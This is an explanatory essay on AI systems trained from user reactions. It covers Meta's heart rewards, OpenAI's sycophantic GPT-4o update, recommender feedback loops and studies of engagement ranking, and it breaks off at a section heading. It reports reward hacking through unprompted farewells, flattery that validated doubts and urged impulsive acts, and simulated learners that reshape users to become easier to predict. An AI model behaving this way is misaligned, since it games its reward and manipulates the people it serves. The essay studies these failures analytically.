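The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline. If the published scores are on the model's original scale, an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time and to the moderate version's about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. The aggressive version did get less helpful, but describing the drop as a 16% loss makes it seem larger than these preference rates do.

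### How much the farewells explain

People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The aggressive version began to say goodbye to users who weren't leaving. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it kept replying with warm farewells. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

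Farewells are the study's main example of reward hacking, but they account for little of the gain. Let $h$ be the chance that an ordinary message gets a heart, $2h$ the chance for a message with "bye", and $s$ the share of messages that contain the word. The average rate is then

$$(1-s)h+s\cdot 2h=h(1+s)$$

When $s$ rises from 0.72% to 2.8%, the average rises by a factor of $1.028/1.0072\approx1.02$. The additional farewells would therefore increase hearts by about 2%, but the aggressive version got 28% more. Farewells could explain the whole increase only if they were about 16 times as likely to get a heart as other messages. Searching for the word "bye" misses farewells such as "have a wonderful day", so the true contribution may be somewhat above 2%, but most of the gain must have come from something else.

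The most likely source of the gains is tone. The new answers scored as more positive on a program that rates sentiment, and they contained more exclamation marks. The gains were greatest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Length can't explain them, since it changed by no more than 2%.

So if Meta had banned unnecessary farewells, most of what the reward changed would have remained. It is much less clear that the remaining changes were bad, since someone having a bad day may well be better off with a warmer answer. But a heart doesn't show whether a warm answer helped or merely felt nice, and Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at separating factual answers from false ones. The model also sometimes gave lower scores to answers that rightly refused a request, because users rarely leave a heart on a refusal.

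Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. That should discourage a goodbye in the middle of a conversation, but only if such a goodbye gets a low helpfulness score. The reward also credits each message with its own predicted heart and doesn't count the rest of the conversation, which an early farewell cuts short.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

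Meta ran its aggressive version as an experiment, but OpenAI released an updated model with a related fault to all ChatGPT users, when the company counted 500 million weekly users. The model was sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

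The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point worse than a candid one on the primary reward and 2 points better on signals of what users like. If those signals have a weight of $w$ and the primary reward has the rest, flattery changes the total reward by

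$$2w-(1-w)=3w-1$$

Flattery loses as long as $w$ is below one third. A change that raises $w$ from 0 to 0.2 leaves flattery 0.4 points behind, so an engineer who tests that change alone sees nothing wrong. The same is true of a second change of the same size. Together, the two changes raise $w$ to 0.4, which puts flattery 0.2 points ahead.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and in an A/B test the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the release tests evaluated sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against test results that were all positive. It relied on the test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

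OpenAI's A/B test results, like Cursor's, were less independent of the training than they may have seemed. The tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people use the product, and the training had just rewarded the model for some of the same reactions.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

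A reporter for Fortune (2025) wrote that ChatGPT had called material for an outline "amazing" and "a game-changer". The compliments felt good until the reporter wondered whether the chatbot would ever point out a second-rate idea. If the reporter had given a thumbs-up before then, it would have counted as a success in the training data.

The feedback in this episode came from live use, but no public evidence shows that GPT-4o was learning continuously from its users, as Cursor's model does. OpenAI describes five major updates in the model's first year, each with its own training and tests. Staff could therefore inspect the new version before release, and some noticed the problem. One part of ChatGPT has since come closer to live training. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI continuously trains the router that selects a model for each request, using signals such as users switching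 models.

### What later reporting adds

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. They report that the April version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH, stood out among a handful of candidates in A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. After the rollback, OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

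The April reward cannot fully explain the sycophancy, because GG, the version OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, traces GPT-4o's popularity largely to an older use of feedback. ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on which one they chose. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

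Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases show how much a quick reaction can miss. They do not measure the effect of the April reward, since HH was in general use for only a few days and people in crisis may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. At the time, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it had no large-scale record of these outcomes.

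### Whether a slower signal would have helped

In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This sounds like the natural remedy for a bad proxy, but it depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. HH did well on daily return as well as on immediate preference. If the company had replaced thumbs with a reward for coming back, it could have ended up with the same model. (Social media companies met this problem earlier, when they ranked posts by engagement.)

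In 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used it most. This does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may use chatbots more. But a reward for usage would still give the most weight to a group that was doing badly.

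An experiment with 2,405 people by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues, published in Science, gives better evidence about cause. Lee (2026) summarises it in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on AI sycophancy. After one conversation with a flattering chatbot, participants were surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make up. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Yet they trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. They only said they intended to return, which is weaker evidence than a record of their returning. If the finding holds in ordinary use, both a quick rating and a measure of whether users return would reward the behaviour that made people less willing to repair a quarrel.

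A delayed measure helps only if people find out in the meantime whether the advice was good, and if the measure records what they found. A programmer will often discover that an edit was faulty, but someone who follows a chatbot's poor advice and never apologises to a friend may never learn that the advice was poor.

OpenAI added a more direct check for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early live tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, which suggests that the improvement was not limited to the test prompts. OpenAI does not say whether it used the same scoring method for training and measurement. If it did, any flattery the method missed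 would have gone unpenalized in training and uncounted in the results.

OpenAI also promised in May 2025 to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. In October it updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. The company's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, and that OpenAI now also tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

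Companies still have commercial reasons to use quick reactions. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman asked staff in December to make "better use of user signals".

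## Recommenders that learn from data they have shaped

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products each user sees. Companies were training them on clicks and likes long before they trained chatbots on thumbs-ups. Companies also repeatedly retrain recommenders on users' reactions to the systems' own choices, so recommenders provide evidence about the effects of repeated training, which Meta's one-off training on hearts could not.

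A recommender picks a few items from perhaps millions, records how the user reacts, trains on those reactions and picks again. The log contains no reactions to items the user never saw, so the recommender's choices determine which reactions it can learn from. Missing chatbot ratings are different, because users who leave no rating have at least read the answer.

Suppose a site has two videos, A and B, and each gets a click from 10% of the people who see it. The site first shows each video to one person. The person who sees A clicks and the person who sees B does not, so the site estimates a click rate of 100% for A and 0% for B. From then on, it always shows the video with the higher estimate. After another 1,000 people have seen A, about 100 of them have clicked, and A's estimate has fallen to about 10%, which is correct. B's estimate stays at 0% because nobody sees B any more. An engineer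 who checked the latest predictions against the latest clicks would find nothing wrong, because all the new data is about A.

Showing the videos in proportion to their clicks makes the split less extreme but doesn't prevent it. If the site credits each video with one click at the start, then after one real click on A the counts are 2 and 1, and A gets two thirds of the views. Both videos turn views into clicks at the same rate, so A's expected share of all later clicks is also two thirds. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. A's share eventually settles at a random level, and the one early click gives that level a 75% chance of being above one half.

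The usual remedy is to explore by showing some items that the system does not expect to do best. If the site in the first example showed B once in every 20 recommendations, B would have about 50 views and five clicks after 1,000 recommendations, and the site's estimate of B's click rate would be close to the truth.

### Correcting for what earlier versions showed

YouTube's engineers faced this problem with an agent that chose among millions of videos. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, trained it with REINFORCE, a basic form of the policy update that Cursor's training also relies on. Cursor collects fresh reactions to each version of its model, but the YouTube team learned from logs that several earlier policies had produced. To correct for this, they weighted each logged reaction by how much more or less often the new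 policy would make the same choice:

$$\nabla J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}\,R\,\nabla\ln\pi(a)\right]$$

Here $\beta$ is the old policy that generated the log and $\pi$ is the new one. If the old policy showed a video 2% of the time and the new one would show it 10% of the time, each logged reaction to it gets a weight of five.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation from the YouTube paper that shows the effect of the weights. There are ten items, and item $i$ has a reward of $i$. The old policy shows item $i$ with probability $(11-i)/55$, so it picks the worst item 18% of the time and the best one less than 2%. Without the weights, the learner learns to choose each item in proportion to its reward times its frequency in the log, and so in proportion to $i(11-i)$. It picks items 5 and 6 most often, and the best item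 only as often as the worst. The average reward rises from 4 to only 5.5. With the weights, the learner learns to pick the best item, and the average reward is 10.

YouTube shows several videos at once, but the basic correction tends to put almost all the probability on one, so Chen and colleagues added a version for lists. In a second simulation, where the two best items had rewards of 10 and 9, this version split the probability between them at roughly 60 to 40. In live tests on YouTube, the list version raised viewing time by 0.85%, and adding data from exploration raised it by 0.07%. Gains this small can matter to a company of YouTube's size, but viewing time is a proxy, so the tests don't show whether viewers were better off.

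Reweighting cannot recover reactions to a video that the old policy never showed. If the old policy showed a video once in 10,000 recommendations and the new one would show it once in ten, each reaction gets a weight of 1,000, and a few stray clicks can dominate the update. The problem grows when engineers credit a recommendation for what happens later in a visit. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), which builds on the YouTube method, multiplies the weights of successive recommendations. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, the combined weight is about 58.

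The correction adjusts for which videos the old policy showed, but not for how those videos changed the people who watched them and their reactions.

### Narrower habits and stronger tastes

A recommender can narrow what people watch even if their tastes never change. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Each user chose items by combining a fairly good estimate of how much they would enjoy each one with its place in the recommended list. An item in tenth place got about 16% of the weight it would have had in first place.

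The researchers measured how alike two users' histories were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. Two people who have each watched ten videos, five of them the same, score 5/15, or about 0.33. They then compared these scores with those under an ideal recommender with complete information about everyone's tastes.

When a recommender trained only once, similar users became slightly more alike than the ideal and then drifted back. When it retrained at every step on data it had influenced, they kept growing more alike but didn't enjoy their choices more. Users whose histories had converged most with their nearest neighbour's also tended to lose the most compared with the ideal. In a preliminary trial, weighting the data reduced the convergence and improved the recommendations, which suggests that corrections similar to YouTube's help with this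 part of the problem.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let the tastes themselves move. Their simulation includes items for which a click raises the user's interest $\mu$ by a small amount $\delta$, while ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. The chance of a click is $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, so each showing changes the interest, on average, by

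$$\delta\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-\mu}}-1\right)$$

This is positive when $\mu$ is above zero and negative when it is below. So as long as the recommender keeps showing the item, a mild liking grows and a mild dislike deepens. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues call an interest degenerate if it moves ever further from where it began.

Because the runaway interests follow from the assumed rule, the simulation cannot show that real tastes behave this way. It is more useful for comparing recommenders. A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly drove them to extremes faster than ones that had to learn from clicks, and random recommendations were slowest, so better predictions can speed up the loop. Exploration can slow the loop by spreading the user's attention, or speed it up by helping the system discover which items people get hooked on. As a remedy, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues propose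 steadily adding new items and limiting how often a user sees the same one. Whether a learner comes to exploit its influence on users is a separate question, since most of their recommenders simply showed what they predicted the user would like.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such loops. In the paper, a prediction is performative if it can change the outcome, as a forecast of a bank run can. Companies often retrain a model whenever such changes shift the data, and the paper analyzes where this process ends.

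Suppose a video site predicts how many thousand views a new video will get, and promotes it more if the prediction is high. If the site predicts $\theta$, new videos get a mean of $10+0.5\theta$ thousand views. A model trained to minimise squared error on the latest data predicts the mean of that data. Before any promotion the mean is 10, so the first model predicts 10. Promoting videos on that basis raises the mean to 15. The retrained model predicts 15, which raises the mean to 17.5, and further rounds raise it to 18.75, then 19.4, approaching 20. At 20, the prediction produces the mean it predicts, so retraining no longer changes the model.

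Each round halves the prediction's distance to 20 because the coefficient is 0.5. With a coefficient of 1.2, raising the prediction by 1 raises the mean by 1.2. The predictions then grow without limit (10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and so on), though on a real site they would stop growing when the audience ran out.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Retraining converges if changes in the model affect the data weakly enough relative to how sharply the error rises as $\theta$ moves away from its best value. For squared error in the example, the coefficient must lie between $-1$ and $1$.

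A negative coefficient means that outcomes move against the prediction, as when drivers avoid a road because of a traffic forecast. At $-1.2$, each round overshoots the balance point by 20% more than the last. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of later work, describes a method that slows retraining to prevent large jumps. If the engineers move the prediction only halfway to the new mean, each round cuts the distance from the balance point to a tenth, and the predictions settle quickly. At $+1.2$, the distance still grows with the same method, but by 10% a round instead of 20%.

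Retraining can also settle in a bad place. Suppose outcomes always have a mean of 0, but their variance, which measures how widely they spread, is $1-\theta$ for predictions between 0 and 1. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\theta)^2\big]=(1-\theta)+\theta^2$$

The first term is the spread of the outcomes, and the second is the penalty for predicting something other than their mean. Retraining treats the spread as fixed, so it moves straight to $\theta=0$ and stays there, with an error of 1. At $\theta=0.5$ the error is only $0.5+0.25=0.75$, because that prediction halves the spread of the outcomes, which more than makes up for being too high on average.

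The point $\theta=0$ is performatively stable and $\theta=0.5$ is performatively optimal, in the terms that Mandal and colleagues later applied to rewards. No prediction in the allowed range does worse than the stable one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable point can be the worst choice in other settings too, and that it can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points are close together when the model has only a weak effect on the data and the measure of error is well behaved.

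When the outcomes are people's choices, reaching the optimum can again involve influencing those people. For instance, a recommender can make users' interests more alike so that their clicks are easier to predict.

### What engagement ranking puts in front of people

Simulations and theory show what these loops could do. The best evidence of what happens on real platforms comes from social media feeds, most of which rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent.

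*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examined Twitter's ranking in February 2023. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that the user followed. The users rated both sets, mixed together in random order. Since people choose whom to follow, the comparison helps separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of that choice.

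The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary within the chronological feed. A positive number means the ranked feed scored higher.

| Users' rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Strength of political leaning | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | – | +0.24 |
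| Reader's feeling about the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling about their own side | – | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. But as the last row shows, they liked its political tweets less than those they would have seen in a chronological feed. A reward based on engagement would still be higher for the ranked feed.

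Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same tweets by whether users said they wanted to see them. This reduced anger and attacks on the user's own side, but attacks on the other side remained about as common. The experiment ranked only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had selected, so a platform with more posts to choose from might get a different result.

The audit looked at a single moment, so it could not observe a loop. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) offers a clue to how one might run on X, formerly Twitter. In autumn 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users' own values correlated moderately with those in posts from accounts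 they followed (0.30 on average), but negatively with the values the algorithm promoted (−0.15). The mismatch was clear for Democrats (−0.23) and slight for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republicans' correlation was slightly positive.

Replies could explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that did not fit theirs. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions in the study, but if each counted 27 times as much as any other reaction, they would supply about two thirds of the total signal. Users who reply to posts they disagree with would then be shown more of them.

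Epstein and colleagues present this loop as a hypothesis that still needs a causal test. They have only 961 individual reactions, from 149 people. If 6.8% of these were replies, the argument depends on about 65 replies.

Automated accounts show more clearly how a feed responds to behaviour, because researchers control everything the accounts watch. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 week-long runs with such accounts. On the first day, most accounts watched up to 400 videos that favoured one party. For the next six days, they watched whatever TikTok recommended. The first day's viewing still affected recommendations several days later. The share of political videos jumped after that day and then declined, but it stayed well above the level for accounts that had skipped the partisan viewing.

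Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more videos aligned with their side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more material from the opposing side, most of it attacks on Democrats. Likes, comments and viewing figures did not explain these differences, and Ibrahim and colleagues could not determine what did. They could classify only the 23% of distinct videos that had transcripts.

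### What ranking does to opinions

Studies that use automated accounts can't measure changes in opinion, and the users in Milli's study reported how they felt immediately after reading a tweet. To find out whether ranking has a lasting effect on people's views, researchers have to alter feeds and survey users weeks later.

Early results suggested that changing people's feeds does not change their political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Engagement fell and the political content changed, but the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports a related experiment in which people saw fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. They reacted to fewer such posts in total, but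 reacted more often to the ones they saw. Neither time on Facebook nor polarisation changed significantly.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, suspected that these tests had come too late. If a ranked feed changes people when they first use it, switching it off years later may not change them back. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the experiment could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

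Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 takes someone from the middle of the range to about the 55th percentile. On individual questions, people were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one.

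Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. That half of the experiment had about 3,760 participants and the other half had about 1,200, so a small sample can't explain the difference.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry largely to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. This also changed what these users would have seen in a chronological feed, which the algorithm does not rank. Posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common there than in the feeds of people who had never switched, an increase of about 60%.

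This is evidence of an exposure loop from a live platform, and it conflicts with an assumption in Perdomo and colleagues' theory of performative prediction, that a given model always produces the same data regardless of what came before it. On X, the same chronological setting produces a different feed after a few weeks with the algorithm, so restoring an old ranking model does not return the audience to its earlier state.

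The evidence that the effect lasts is indirect, however. The experiment did not turn the algorithmic feed on and then off again for anyone, so the conclusion comes from comparing two groups of users. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but the groups may also have differed in ways the survey missed. The shift in opinion appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, and it reflects what X promoted in 2023.

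A more targeted change to the feed did affect polarisation. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week in summer 2024. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. The extension moved these posts down for some participants, cutting their exposure by 91%, and added more for others, raising their exposure by 23%.

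People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, with a 95% range of 0.2 to 4.1. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder, with a range of 0.2 to 4.8. Each result is barely distinguishable from zero, but the evidence is stronger because the two changes had opposite effects of similar size. Anger and sadness also changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 while people used the feed, but no difference remained in the survey afterwards.

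Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, but their test was too small to show whether a platform could adopt the milder feed without losing engagement. Participants who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, against 0.52% in the comparison group, and even this doubling was not statistically significant.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Two moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. The other three added posts from reliable news sources, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or posts that contradicted political stereotypes.

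On average, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. This effect is small, and the study had ten main outcomes. If those were independent, at least one would be significant by chance about 40% of the time. The result is more believable because all five alternatives had estimated effects in the same direction and because Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size. The study found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

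The effect on daily use differed between platforms. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking does not always balance engagement and social benefit as well as it could. On X, at least, some changes to the ranking appear to improve both.

These results also help explain why turning on X's algorithm did not affect polarisation. A ranked feed differs from a chronological one in many ways, such as showing more entertainment and less news, whereas the browser extensions targeted the posts that researchers expected to matter. Whether ranking changes opinions therefore depends on what it promotes and which opinions researchers measure.

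All of these experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so people who post for a living had no reason to adapt to the new rankings. The platforms also kept training on everyone's reactions. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) models how engagement-driven ranking reshapes an audience over time, and finds that it makes the audience more extreme and polarized. Stray and colleagues expect that a more constructive ranking would have larger benefits if a whole platform adopted it, because creators would change what they post, but their experiment could not test this. A platform could come closer to testing it by training separate ranking models on separate groups of users for several months, although the groups would still influence each other through creators who post to both.

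## When a learner finds that it can change its users

A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by getting better at predicting the users it has, or by making recommendations that change those users so that they are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. The theory of performative prediction concerns where retraining ends up when such shifts occur, whereas Krueger and colleagues study when training will favour a behaviour because of the shift it causes.

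Suppose a news site has 500 sports fans, whose clicks it predicts correctly 90% of the time, and 500 politics readers, whose clicks it predicts correctly 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 75%. If it annoys 300 politics readers so much that they leave, its accuracy rises to about 81%. This change in who uses the system is called covariate shift. Accuracy would also rise, to 82.5%, if everyone stayed but the politics readers became hooked on one kind of story and their clicks became 75% predictable. This change in what the same people want is called concept shift. The site can detect the departures by counting its readers, but detecting the change in taste requires knowing what those readers wanted before.

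Such shifts can be desirable. A collision warning system is meant to prevent crashes, and preventing them changes its own data. But a news recommender that drives away unpredictable readers has changed its task instead of getting better at it.

### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and experience, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

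The news site's recommender has an incentive to drive away politics readers because they are harder to predict. The incentive stays hidden if each update depends only on whether the latest prediction was right, since the update then doesn't include the benefit of those readers leaving. Engineers might later adopt a training method that reveals the incentive. Even then, the recommender might not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles make people leave.

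A recommender's good record may therefore depend on a training detail that nobody chose for safety. If an engineer changed that detail, the system could behave differently even with the same reward. Watching a complex system won't reliably show whether an incentive is hidden from the learner or merely hard to pursue, so Krueger and colleagues built tests simple enough that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

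### Two small tests

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best honest predictions are 0 and 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no variance in the next round, so it is easy to predict. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest predictions have a total squared error of 2 per round. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for one number adds 0.25 to the error on that number and removes the error of 1 on the other, for a total of about 1.25. A learner fails the test if it learns to do this.

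The second test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The agent's opponent is its own choice from the previous round. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. An agent averages 0 if it always cooperates and −½ if it always defects. Cooperation represents giving up reward now to change the environment in a way that brings more later, such as giving up a click today to make a user easier to please tomorrow.

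Krueger and colleagues set the training algorithm to count only the current round's reward. Engineers may want such a *myopic* learner because changing users increases reward only later, so the learner should have no incentive to do it. A properly myopic agent defects, so cooperation counts as failure here, even though it would normally seem the better behaviour.

Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which tunes the training process. It trains many learners in parallel and, at fixed intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also varies settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. With the outer loop, learners often failed both tests, although the reward and the inner training step were unchanged. Learners failed more often with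 larger populations, which are more likely to contain a few cooperators by chance, and with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more opportunities to copy them.

### Why the outer loop responds to later effects

The inner training step compares two actions in the same situation, whereas the outer loop compares learners in situations that their own past actions created. Let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for action $a$ after previous action $s$, with $C$ for cooperating and $D$ for defecting. Then

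$$r(s,C)-r(s,D)=-\tfrac12\qquad\text{but}\qquad r(C,C)-r(D,D)=+\tfrac12$$

The left-hand difference drives the inner updates, which push every learner towards defecting. The right-hand difference is a steady cooperator's advantage over a steady defector, and it determines which of the two the outer loop copies.

This advantage exists even if the outer loop scores only a single round, because a learner's last choice usually matches its present one. Suppose one of five cooperators switches to defecting. It scores ½ at first, so the outer loop copies it. A round later it plays against its own defection and scores −½, while the remaining cooperators still score 0. Once its copy is in the same position, the defectors have the lowest scores and the outer loop replaces them with copies of cooperators.

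Krueger and colleagues tested the explanation with an outer loop that instead adjusts a learner to raise its total reward over an interval. The learner cooperated only when the interval was longer than one round, so that the total included the later benefit of cooperating.

They also found failures without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates how much reward each action brings. A myopic version received rewards for defecting mostly when it had also defected the time before, and rewards for cooperating mostly when it had also cooperated the time before. Its estimates therefore drifted towards the same misleading comparison, −½ for defecting against 0 for cooperating. The agent learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers gave it an artificial memory of a bad defection and started it in the cooperative state. Otherwise, it always learned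 to defect. The result shows that a myopic setting does not guarantee myopic behaviour, though it does not show that ordinary Q-learning often fails this way.

### The simulated news site

The third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type become more likely to return if they like the top article and less likely if they don't. They also become more interested in that article's topic, because people find claims more believable when they have seen them before.

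Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders to predict clicks, with and without the outer loop, which copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps. They repeated the experiment 20 times. With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, the user base changed faster, and users' interests changed both faster and more overall. The site usually ended up with a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

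Better predictions alone could speed up these changes, as they did in earlier simulations of recommenders, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those trained with the outer loop caused larger changes than the others above 60% accuracy, and smaller ones below it. This suggests that the outer loop selected for the changes themselves, at least among strong predictors. However, the researchers had built the changes into the simulation, so it shows only that a training method can amplify them, not how large they are on a real news site.

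One proposed remedy is *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so it no longer has an advantage when the outer loop compares them. In both small tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

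Rotation did not noticeably reduce the shifts on the simulated news site. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable there because the copies of the site drift apart, so a recommender that suits one audience may not suit the next. Real audiences would differ too, so the failure on the news site is probably more relevant to companies than the success in the small tests.

### A/B tests as an outer loop

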